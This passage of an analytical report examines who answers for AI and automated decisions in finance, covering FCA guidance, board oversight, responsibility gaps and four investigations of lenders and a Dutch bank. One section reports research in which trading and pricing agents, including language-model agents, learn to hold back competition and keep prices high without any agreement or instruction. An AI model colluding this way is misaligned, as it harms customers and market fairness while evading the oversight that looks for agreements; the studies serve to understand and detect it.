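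| Major AI and cloud providers under direct oversight | Nine suppliers designated, none of them a specialist AI developer |

The Bank was already doing a fair amount of research and monitoring, so the charge of "wait and see" was unfair in that respect. The charge is more persuasive when applied to what an individual manager has to do. A manager who asked in January what would count as reasonable steps for an AI system had to wait until October for the first examples.

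Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) traces these examples to a commitment the FCA made in March in response to the Committee. The FCA asked firms in an online survey what they found difficult, and published 20 short case studies on 19 October. The case studies apply to AI that a firm builds or buys, including AI embedded in other software.

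The FCA does not expect senior managers to be technical experts. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), they need enough understanding to oversee and challenge the AI in their own area, and it is good practice for them to take responsibility for its risks from the design stage. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA shares Ben Green's worry that human review can give false comfort. If people keep having to step in because a system produces bad results, the firm should consider changing the system.

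The FCA's examples of poor practice include firms that accepted vendors' assurances without testing them, and one that had to redesign its product when the supplier retired the underlying model, according to National Law Review. In the speech that launched the examples, the FCA said that many firms were still spending too little on governance, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. One firm had done better by setting up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before launch.

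Lawyers disagreed about how much the examples settled. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, reported warnings from lawyers that the FCA was ready to act on failings it had found at more than 200 companies. A month later, Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the findings did little to clarify what the FCA expects. If both are right, senior managers are in an uncomfortable position, because the FCA might act on failings before they know clearly what it expects of them.

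Under the FCA's statement on AI agents, issued on 24 November, senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of AI in their area, and make sure that controls and escalation routes suit those risks. Firms must also be able to show that they know how autonomous their systems are and how to control them in "stress situations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The FCA listed fines, public censure, bans on individuals and prosecution among its possible responses. It also planned an Agentic Policy Sprint for firms, policymakers and technology companies, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, so it was evidently still developing its position.

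For the drifting credit model, this helps with what happened in the autumn but hardly at all with the spring. In the autumn, the executive clearly needed an escalation route and needed to use it. None of the law firms summarising the FCA's publications reports how far refusals may move before a manager has to step in, how often a manager should look, or what testing of a supplier's assurances is enough when only the supplier can inspect the model. Addleshaw Goddard's unlucky 5% therefore remain as arguable as before.

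The FCA has a reasonable case for leaving some limits open, because a limit that suits a mortgage model would not suit a fraud filter, and firms tend to manage to a fixed number once they have one. But worked examples with figures would help a head of lending much more than another reminder to be proportionate. The FCA could publish them without making the figures rules, and say which manager it would have pursued in each case and from what date.

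### What a board can see

The FCA expects boards to set the firm's AI strategy and risk appetite, and to receive regular information on results. Most directors are part-time. The chair and the heads of the main committees are senior managers under the regime, but ordinary non-executive directors are not, and must follow a smaller set of conduct rules.

Deloitte's *Governance of AI* (2025) surveyed 695 directors and executives across industries in 56 countries. Two-thirds said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in the previous survey, and 31% said AI was not on the board's agenda. Boards have had another year to learn, and banks' boards may know more than most, but the boards that APRA criticised for relying on suppliers' presentations belonged to large institutions.

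Better reports might help directors more than a course in machine learning. In the example, a typical page for the bank's board might list 60 models, 57 green and three amber, with the date of each validation. The drifting credit model would be one of the 57 green ones. If the page also showed that refusals had risen from 25% to 35%, a director who had never heard of a stability index could ask why. That director could also ask how many refusals the bank reversed after complaints and when somebody last tested the off switch.

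Many British firms report no ongoing monitoring of their AI, so their boards may be unable to get these figures even if they ask for them.

American directors face a looser duty. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the company but must show bad faith, meaning that the directors either made no real effort to set up a reporting system or consciously ignored its warnings. The judge in the founding case, *Caremark* (1996), called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose board had no process for monitoring food safety before a fatal listeria outbreak.

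A bank's board that received the green page every month would probably not be liable under *Caremark*, because it had a reporting system that raised no alarm. Directors also owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so people the bank wrongly refused could not sue under it. American bank regulators can fine or ban individuals directly, as the OCC did with several former Wells Fargo executives after staff opened accounts without customers' permission. The practical difference from Britain is therefore smaller than the difference in company law.

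### Is it fair to blame the manager?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it is harder to blame anyone for what learning machines do. We normally hold people responsible for something only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave, and the operator takes over responsibility by using it as instructed. A machine that keeps learning may follow rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote or could have foreseen. Matthias thought that if nobody had enough control, it would be unjust to blame anyone, and society would have to accept this gap in responsibility or give up such machines.

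The argument is strongest for a single decision, since nobody at the bank chose to refuse the woman with the phone bill. But someone did decide to deploy the model and how closely to monitor it. An executive who cannot predict a system's behaviour usually knows that, and can take it into account before approving the system.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warned that people can be blamed for things they barely controlled. The title refers to the part of a car that crushes in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. The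 pilots received much of the public criticism.

An underwriter with 25 seconds for each approval is in a similar position. The senior managers regime offers some protection against this, because it directs the regulator's attention to people who could have hired more underwriters. It could also create a crumple zone at the top. If the chief executive demands a new system by March and the board approves the budget, a chief operating officer who had doubts may still be the one whose statement of responsibilities includes technology. Whether it is fair to blame that officer depends largely on whether they could have refused.

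Supporters of strict accountability want managers to refuse. A manager who will pay for a system's failures has a reason to turn down one that nobody can control, or to choose a simpler one. Jonathan Hall's 2024 warning to managers of trading algorithms relies on this effect. The reasoning fits in a line. If *b* is what the manager gains by deploying the system, *q* the chance of a serious failure, *s* the chance of a sanction after one, and *F* the cost of that sanction to the manager, then a self-interested manager deploys it when

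*b* > *q* × *s* × *F*.

Suppose the system would add £20,000 to the manager's bonus but has a 5% chance of failing seriously, and a sanction would cost the manager £500,000 in fines and lost pay. If one serious failure in ten leads to a sanction, the expected cost is £2,500, so the manager goes ahead. The expected cost rises to £25,000 if every serious failure leads to a sanction, and the manager declines.

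If punishment were certain, however, a manager would also decline a system that failed half as often as the clerks it replaced, because nobody reported the clerks' mistakes to the FCA under the manager's name. The evidence to the Treasury Committee about firms holding back can support either side, because some of those firms were probably right to hold back, and others may have kept a worse process that was safer for the manager in charge.

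A test of reasonable steps deals with this better than strict liability because it gives a defence to a manager who has checked a system and can stop it. The test deters carelessness only if managers expect regulators to enforce it, so its effect again depends on *s*. Addleshaw Goddard says most of the regime's enforcement history predates the AI era, and lawyers writing about the FCA's 2026 publications could cite no case of a senior manager being punished for an AI system's decision.

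The closest British case concerns an ordinary computer system. In April 2018, TSB moved more than five million customers to a new banking platform. Sabis, owned by the same Spanish group as TSB, had built the platform and was to run it. The data moved across successfully, but the platform failed at once and many customers could not reach their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time, £81,620.

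Abarca had obtained written confirmation from Sabis that it was ready, but parts of the confirmation described what Sabis's own suppliers expected to do, not what they had finished. The PRA found that he should have pressed for more and had not made sure TSB kept reassessing whether Sabis was able to do the job. He was at fault for relying on a supplier's word, and the PRA did not have to show that he could have found the faults himself. Most firms in the 2026 British survey also relied on their suppliers' word for their most important third-party AI systems. An executive who cannot examine how a model works can therefore still fall short by failing to question the people who can.

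American regulators have punished individuals for making exaggerated claims about AI. In 2024, the SEC settled charges against the investment adviser Rimar Capital and its chief executive, Itai Liptz, over false statements about an AI system for trading clients' money. Liptz agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty. The SEC did not need a new theory of responsibility because a person had made the statements.

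### When the rule depends on intent

The duty of responsibility applies only if the firm has committed a breach, and some breaches depend on intent. American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. A spoofer might enter large buy orders, wait for other traders to raise the price, sell to them and then cancel the buy orders. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders as prices move, so cancelling is not suspicious in itself.

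Michael Coscia, the first American convicted of spoofing, used a program that placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. At his trial in 2015, the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act "like a decoy", so his instructions showed his intent. A firm that trains a learning algorithm may instruct it only to make money within certain limits. If the algorithm learns that large, brief orders are profitable, a prosecutor could find the same pattern of trading but no evidence that anyone asked for decoys.

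British civil law deals with this better than criminal law does. The FCA can fine a firm for orders that give a misleading signal about supply or price without proving that anyone intended to mislead. The criminal offences generally require a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness. A manager who saw a report of the pattern and let the algorithm continue might meet that requirement, so a firm that examines its own algorithms creates evidence against its managers as well as protection for them. The civil rule at least removes most of the advantage of not examining them.

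Collusion is a harder case. Competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices, or to coordinate in ways that amount to an agreement, but it generally permits each to watch the others and independently decide not to compete too fiercely. With human traders, investigators look for messages and meetings, but two algorithms might produce the same result as collusion without either.

### Collusion without an agreement

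In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which a few informed traders have private information about what an asset is worth. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. An informed trader who buys heavily pushes the price up and reveals the information, so the informed traders earn more as a group if each trades less. Competition should prevent this restraint, because each gains by trading a little more than the others.

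The informed traders are programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each keeps an estimate *Q* of the long-run profit from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each round, it adjusts the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here π is the profit just made, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and δ sets how much weight future profit gets. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. It cannot communicate with the other programs and has no instruction to cooperate. The programs nevertheless learned to trade less aggressively, and earned more than they would have under competition. Prices also reflected less of the informed traders' information.

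The programs learned to hold back in two ways. When there was little random trading, they learned something like a threat. If the price moved so far that somebody must have traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while. Suppose two funds each earn £14,000 a day when both hold back and £10,000 when both compete. A fund that competes while the other holds back earns £20,000 for one day, but five days of competition follow. It gains £6,000 on the first day and then loses 5 × £4,000 = £20,000, so it does better to hold back.

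When random trading was heavy, a threat of this kind could not work, because nobody could tell aggressive trading from random trading. The programs still traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji call "artificial stupidity". Suppose aggressive trading earns £12,000 a day on average but varies widely, while cautious trading reliably earns £10,000. After a few bad days, a program's estimate for aggressive trading falls below £10,000, so it mostly stops trading that way and rarely sees the good days that would correct the estimate. If the estimate is too high, the program keeps trading aggressively and the results correct it. Programs with the same flaw therefore all drift towards caution, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove a conspiracy.

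A simulated market with a handful of similar programs is very different from a real one, where firms use different methods, rivals enter and leave, and people intervene when profits change. Earlier work on shop prices attracted the same objection. Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning programs could learn to keep prices high, but typically only after hundreds of thousands of rounds. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how those programs worked in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

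Slow learning is now a weaker objection to simulations of algorithmic collusion. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on language models quickly settled on high prices in simulated markets, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied real German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms, and found that where two or three stations competed, margins rose only once all of them had adopted one. Petrol prices are easy to observe and the rivals are fixed, so neither result shows that trading firms' algorithms collude, but together they make it hard to dismiss the simulations as an oddity of Q-learning.

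Breeden told the Committee that the Bank of England was using simulations and working with foreign counterparts to learn when AI trading agents might herd, making the same trades and worsening a crisis. The work might also explore whether firms could write public policy aims into the agents' objectives.

If two trading firms' algorithms did learn to hold back from competing with each other, the executives in charge would probably not be liable under the law on collusion. Without an agreement, neither firm would have broken that law, so the regulator could not show a breach by the firm, which the duty of responsibility requires first. A case about controls would be more promising. Britain's rules on algorithmic trading already require firms to test and monitor their algorithms, and a regulator could ask the head of trading whether anyone had run the algorithm against copies of itself before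 deploying it.

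## What happened when authorities investigated automated decisions?

Before an authority can punish a firm or its managers, it has to show that the firm broke a rule, and most of the evidence is in the firm's own records. Investigators of the accidents at Knight Capital and Citigroup knew which morning to examine in each case. Decisions about customers are harder to investigate because wrong refusals look much like right ones and may be scattered over several years.

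In four investigations that ended between 2021 and 2025, outsiders tried to find out whether a firm's automated decisions were fair or its checks adequate. Three concerned American lenders, and the fourth concerned a Dutch bank's controls against money laundering. All four left detailed public documents that show what the investigators asked for, what they received and what they achieved.

### The Apple Card complaints

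Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and how much they could borrow. On 7 November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain the difference. An Apple co-founder replied that he had also received much better terms than his wife.

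Within days, the bank reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped its rule that new cardholders had to wait six months before appealing against their terms, which would have applied to both women a month earlier.

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises the Goldman Sachs bank that issued the card, and enforces state and federal laws against discrimination in lending. It began investigating that November, according to Banking Dive. The department obtained several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and complainants, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, according to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

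The Department's statisticians used regression, which can compare women with men who are alike in other respects. In its simplest form,

outcome = *a* + *b* × woman + *c* × credit characteristics + error,

where "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The number *b* is the gap that remains between women and men with the same credit characteristics. The Department concluded that such women and men had similar outcomes. It found no breach of fair lending law and no policy of treating women differently.

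With 400,000 applicants, even a small gap between the approval rates for women and men would stand out. If half the applicants were women and the bank approved half of all applications, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two rates by about 0.16 percentage points, so a real gap of one point would be unmistakable. In a sample of 200 files, chance would typically move the difference by about seven points, and an examiner could not have detected a one-point gap.

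But this kind of regression can't show whether the credit characteristics themselves put women at a disadvantage. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with a long credit record and 40% of those with a short one, whatever their sex. If 70% of the men and 50% of the women have long records, the lender approves 68% of the men and 60% of the women. The regression gives a *b* of zero because record length accounts for the whole gap.

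The Department found differences like this between spouses, such as couples in which only one spouse was named on the mortgage. Lenders may lawfully consider credit history, but the Department warned that it can carry past discrimination into today's scores. The published report doesn't give the regression's variables or coefficients, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was before the Department adjusted for credit characteristics.

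The Department also asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had complained to the Department. The bank did so every time, citing factors such as income, debt and missed payments, and the Department found none of these factors unlawful. Customers had found it harder to get explanations. American lenders must send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit, but the Department noted that the law did not require them to explain a low credit limit to an accepted applicant.

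The Department published its report in March 2021, 16 months after the complaints, and imposed no penalty. It criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, and thought pressure to launch by a set date had made these problems worse. By then, Apple's website explained how the bank set credit terms, and the companies had started a programme that gave some refused applicants steps to follow towards approval. More than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had got a card.

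The Department, unlike the customers, could see the decisions and learn the reasons for them. But the bank raised the two women's limits without the Department's intervention, after their husbands had complained to a large audience.

### Upstart's monitor

Upstart runs an American lending platform. Its machine-learning model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, using some information that traditional credit scores leave out, such as where they studied. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study of educational data in lending. The group concluded that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly served Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, and several senators wrote to the company.

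Upstart then made a private agreement with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. The agreement calls the firm a neutral and independent monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). Because the firm was not a supervisory authority, it could not order Upstart to change anything or fine it for refusing.

The monitor had no power, but in return it got unusually good access to a working lender's model and data. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the monitor's four public reports, identified no single input that seemed likely to be a proxy for race, national origin or sex, though the monitor could not rule out that the model combined several inputs into one.

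The monitor did find a significant gap in approvals for Black applicants. Among other measures, it used the adverse impact ratio, which divides a group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. It considered the gap large enough to matter if the ratio was below 0.90. In the invented example above, the ratio is 60/68, or 0.88, so a lender whose regression showed no gap could still fall below the monitor's threshold.

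A low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, but under the monitor's method it prompts a search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the lender's legitimate purposes but produces a smaller gap. American law can require a lender to adopt such a model if it serves those purposes as well as the original does.

The monitor identified an alternative it thought would probably have worked. Upstart updated the model before the monitor had finished its analysis, so the monitor could only recommend how to test later versions. Outside investigators will often have this problem, because a company can retrain a model before people agree on what was wrong with the previous version.

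The monitor and Upstart then failed to agree on how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. Suppose the original model scores 80.0 for accuracy, with a standard error of 0.5, so its true score is probably between 79 and 81. An alternative with a smaller gap scores 79.6. The monitor would accept the alternative because its score falls within that range.

Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. If both are tested on the same loans, an unlucky batch of loans hurts both scores, and most of the luck cancels out:

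Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

If each score has a standard error of 0.5 and the errors have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07. The alternative's shortfall of 0.4 is more than five times that, so the alternative is almost certainly a little less accurate, and Upstart would have grounds to reject it.

Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, but it does not show whether the difference matters. With enough test loans, even a trivial shortfall in accuracy would be statistically significant. The comparison also favors the original model, because its developers tuned it to do well on the same measure. The monitor feared that lenders who insisted on equal accuracy would "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, however elaborate their testing.

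The monitor pointed out that some lenders let a model's performance drop by, say, 5% after development before they rebuild it. Such a lender would have trouble arguing that the same drop was unacceptable in a fairer model. Upstart replied that its business depended on outside lenders and investors who were highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor's estimates of the business effects were mixed, and it accepted that a court might take a stricter view than it had.

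Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations and improved the tests it ran before each model update. It kept its own standard for accuracy, and that issue was still unresolved when the monitorship ended in March 2024, more than three years after the agreement. The monitor could see how the model treated different groups and build a possible replacement, but it could not make Upstart use one.

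A supervisor would have had more power but might not have had a clearer standard to apply. The monitor and the parties jointly asked regulators to say how lenders should search for alternatives and when they should adopt them.

### Bunq and the Dutch central bank

Bunq, a Dutch bank that operates through an app, assigned new customers a standard profile of how a regular user behaves, based on data analysis and AI. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives the example of a user aged 18 to 60 with up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. Bunq could then watch for customers who departed from the profile.

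Dutch law requires a bank to establish why a customer wants an account. The supervisor, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), wanted bunq to ask every new customer this explicitly, according to Computable. After an investigation that began in November 2018, DNB issued a formal instruction in July 2019 ordering bunq to correct this and several other failings. Bunq took DNB to court, which banks rarely do.

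The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, ruled on the case on 18 October 2022. It held that the law required bunq to establish the purpose of the relationship but did not prescribe how. The supervisor, DNB, acknowledged in its *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) that the Tribunal had found several of the breaches insufficiently substantiated. DNB had objected to bunq's method without adequately showing that the method failed to do what the law required.

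Bunq (2022) called this a landmark victory for the use of modern technology against money laundering. The victory was partial, because the Tribunal upheld DNB's findings that bunq had not properly investigated where some customers' money came from. Bunq's controls were also inadequate for politically exposed persons, such as ministers, whose positions make bribery a greater risk.

By then DNB was well into a second investigation, which concentrated on how bunq had handled particular customers. In the spring of 2022, it obtained a list of customers and their transactions, with numbers in place of names. For private customers, it used a program called an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and picks out the records that separate from the rest after only a few splits. DNB's staff used these results and their own judgment to choose 15 private customers. They selected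 11 businesses by hand and later asked for ten more files, letting bunq choose four of them.

DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), its decision to fine the bank, examines four high-risk customers in detail. One was a flower trader whose profile listed expected transactions of €20,000 to €40,000 a month. Bunq's monitoring system raised many alerts about the account, which received large sums from Russia and Belarus, so bunq asked the trader to explain. The trader said it expected a turnover of €1.5 million a month, more than 37 times the top of the expected range. A bunq analyst called this a "very high amount" but considered it justified and proposed closing the matter, and a colleague agreed.

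DNB thought the trader's answers should have prompted more questions. The trader had named Kenya, Ecuador, Colombia and Israel among its suppliers' countries, but DNB found no transactions with suppliers or customers in any of them. This suggests that nobody at bunq had compared the answers with the account's transactions, though it does not prove that the trader was laundering money.

In the four files, bunq's staff had often dismissed alerts without giving a reason, or with reasons DNB could not follow. DNB often could not learn why they had dismissed an alert, because bunq had not kept adequate records. When staff did look further, they mostly examined the single transaction and not the customer as a whole. The software had also missed some striking transactions, but it had generated alerts about the flower trader, and the reviewers did not make good use of them.

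DNB fined bunq €2.6 million on 6 May 2025 for its conduct between January 2021 and May 2022. The fine came almost three years after that period ended and four months after bunq had completed a plan to repair its controls.

The prospect of a penalty had also made the repair more awkward. When DNB told bunq in March 2024 that it was considering one, bunq questioned how it could be open with a supervisor that was preparing to punish it. DNB promised not to base a fine on statements it had obtained under compulsion. Supervisors rely on firms to volunteer information, so holding a firm to account may make that firm harder to monitor afterwards.

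Bunq also argued that DNB had chosen the files carelessly. DNB had looked for high-risk and unusual customers, so the files are not evidence of how well bunq monitored its customers in general. But DNB did not need a representative sample to show that bunq had neglected these four customers. DNB rejected bunq's objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed to a court the next month, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025).

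### The Earnest settlement

The Massachusetts attorney general investigated Earnest, an American company that makes and refinances student loans. The attorney general can pursue almost any business under the state's consumer protection law, but is not a financial supervisor. The office published the result on 10 July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Investigators had seen Earnest's policies, details of its models and internal chat messages. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has tested them.

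The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, describes how the lender automated parts of its lending decisions. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college. According to the attorney general, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically refused non-citizens without a green card, before Earnest considered whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects on different groups.

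Human judgment was part of the problem. Until 2018, underwriters could override the refinancing model, and Earnest had no written policy on when they should. An underwriter might, for example, offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases. Earnest then allegedly designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its refinancing decisions. If so, the underwriters' preferences could have continued to affect lending after they lost the power to override the software.

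Earnest's refusal letters sometimes gave the wrong reasons. When employees refused an applicant, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menue that at various times lacked some of the factors the models used. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used software to generate the reasons, but sometimes it produced nothing specific, and an employee had to work out the reason for a refusal without being able to see how the model had produced it. The attorney general could hardly learn the true reasons for those refusals because Earnest's own staff had been guessing.

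Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to follow a long list of rules. It must:

- test its underwriting models for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff;
- keep an inventory of the models with their training data, settings, test results and dates of use;
- stop using the college default rate, school rankings and the automatic green-card rule;
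- use interpretable models, and be able to check the accuracy of every reason in every refusal letter;
- record each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it and the outcome.

Earnest must keep records of its underwriting decisions for four years and give the attorney general raw data on Massachusetts customers on request. If the bank in the £8,000 loan example had kept such records, an investigator could have found the missed phone bill among the inputs and asked whether it was correct.

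The settlement does much less for people Earnest had already refused. It does not require the company to reopen old applications. The attorney general may use the $2.5 million to compensate consumers but does not have to. She also gave up any civil claims against Earnest's officers and employees over the same conduct.

The attorney general may wait 330 days for Earnest's first report under the new controls. Earnest has 180 days to review its compliance, 90 more to correct any problems and another 60 to report. Annual reports follow for three years.

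### Access, time and unclear rules

The four investigators had very different powers, but all obtained enough information to examine how the firm made its decisions. They had more trouble with time, missing reasons and getting the firm to accept their conclusions.

| Case | Basis of the investigation | Time between the decisions and the outcome | Outcome | Where reach failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
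| Apple Card | State supervision and fair lending law | 16 to 19 months | No breach found, but easier appeals and better explanations | Customers could not learn the reasons for their limits |
| Upstart | Private contract | Varied, as monitoring lasted over three years | Better testing, but no agreement on when to adopt a fairer model | The monitor could not require a change |
| Bunq, second investigation | Banking supervision and money-laundering law | About three to four years | Repaired controls and a €2.6 million fine, under appeal in late 2025 | Bunq had often not recorded why it dismissed alerts |
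| Earnest | State consumer protection law | Two years or more for the green-card rule, almost eight or more for the college default rate | $2.5 million and new duties to test, record and report | Staff could not always identify the real reason for a refusal |

These delays include time before anyone started investigating. The Earnest settlement does not give the starting date of the attorney general's investigation, and much of the eight years may have passed before then. Firms also changed some practices before the official outcome. Goldman Sachs dropped its waiting period within days, and Earnest had ended both of the disputed lending rules before it settled. An investigation, or the fear of one, may therefore change a firm's practices sooner than the date of the final document suggests, although the firm may also have had its own reasons to change.

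These four cases can't show how often authorities succeed or how long they usually take. They became public because customers complained, campaigners published a study, a bank sued or a lender settled. Suppose a supervisor finds 100 problems. Firms fix 90 of them privately in one month, and the other ten become public disputes that last three years. The average for the public cases would be 36 months, but the average for all 100 would be 4.5 months.

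Regulators correct some problems without bringing a public case. The New York State Department of Financial Services mentions that over the previous year its routine examinations had uncovered and remedied improper practices at other lenders, including weak safeguards for third parties involved in lending. It did not name the lenders. Public cases also leave out harms that nobody notices, which lead to neither a dispute nor a correction.

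The cases are better evidence of what can go wrong once an authority or monitor has access. The monitor could not persuade Upstart because the law was unclear about how well a fairer model must perform. DNB lost much of its first case against bunq because the law did not specify how a bank must find out what its customers want. In both disputes, the investigators knew a good deal about the firm's system but could not show that the law required the change they wanted.

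DNB had a stronger case when it could point to a flower trader whose turnover was 37 times what bunq had expected. In March 2023, bunq acknowledged that it might accidentally have missed some warning signs in the files, but it had never made a similar concession about its standard profile.

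## Would outcome testing or AI-assisted supervision close the gap?

DNB's best evidence against bunq was how staff had handled one flower trader, and DNB could use it without knowing how bunq's software worked. Supervisors may rarely need that knowledge. For generations they judged banks by losses, complaints and samples of files. They couldn't observe loan officers' reasoning either, and a bank with good results didn't have to explain its officers' hunches. On this view, a supervisor doesn't need access to each decision an AI system makes if the system's results are good.

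Research on human judgment supports the argument. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. People are also inconsistent. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report in *Noise* (2021) that an insurer had its underwriters price the same cases separately. Two underwriters' quotes typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%.

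An investigator can test software more closely than a person. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect if the law required firms to keep the right records. An examiner can change one fact in an application and run the model again to see whether the decision changes. The same test works less well on a loan officer, who would remember the first version.

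### Where software differs from a loan officer

Suppose a bank gets a million loan applications a year. If 200 loan officers each decide 5,000 of them and get 25 wrong, they make 5,000 errors in total. Suppose a single model deciding all the applications would also make 5,000 errors. The officers make different mistakes, so someone whom one officer wrongly refuses may be approved at another branch. But the model's errors may all fall on people with the same unusual record, who will get the same answer however often they apply.

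Repetition also makes an error easier to correct. A bank that finds the flaw can fix the model once and reopen all 5,000 cases, whereas retraining 200 officers would take months. Officers have also made uniform errors when someone in authority told them to. In the 1930s, the US Federal Housing Administration instructed its valuers to mark down neighbourhoods for their racial mix.

Speed matters more for trades and payments than for loans. A supervisor who judges a system by its results has to wait for them, and Knight Capital's losses built up in only 45 minutes.

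Human judgment changes over time, as it did among the tired loan officers at the Chinese lender, but 200 officers don't all change at once. A supplier can change a model for every firm that uses it, and last year's good results would then be evidence about a version no longer in use. The FCA's *Mills Review* points out that after such a change, each firm may notice only a marginal signal, too weak to prompt action.

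It is harder to judge how much the lack of a witness matters. A loan officer's account of a decision may be wrong, but investigators can check it against messages and the accounts of colleagues, including any who objected at the time. At Michael Coscia's spoofing trial, the programmer's testimony about the "decoy" orders showed what Coscia wanted. With an ordinary credit model, investigators can make up for much of the missing testimony by rerunning the case. Rerunning works less well for an AI agent built on a supplier's language model, because the same request can produce a different result and the supplier may have retired the version the agent used.

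So the comparison with loan officers is a fair defence of a stable credit model whose mistakes the bank can put right, but a weak defence of an agent that moves money and changes with every update.

### What approval rates can show

Outcome testing means judging a system by its results across many cases, without examining how it works. A simple version uses the adverse impact ratio from the Upstart case. If a lender approves 48% of group A and 60% of group B, the ratio is 48/60, or 0.80.

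Since 1978, US agencies have treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign in employment decisions. This lender would narrowly avoid that warning but would fail the 0.90 threshold that Upstart's monitor used. The number of applicants also matters, as it did in the Apple Card investigation. A 12-point gap is almost certainly real with 1,000 applicants in each group, but could easily be due to chance with 50 in each.

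A real gap is a good reason to look further, but it doesn't show whether the lender refused any particular applicant for a wrong reason. The ratio can also be a poor guide to whether the lender has improved.

| What the lender does | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 480 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Corrects ten wrongful refusals in each group | 490 of 1,000 | 610 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
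| Approves 120 refused applicants from group A, chosen at random | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Discourages 200 people in group A, all of whom it would have refused, from applying | 480 of 800 | 600 of 1,000 | 1.00 |

In the second row, 20 people get loans they should already have had, but the ratio hardly changes. In the last row, the lender gets a perfect score without lending to anyone it would have turned down before.

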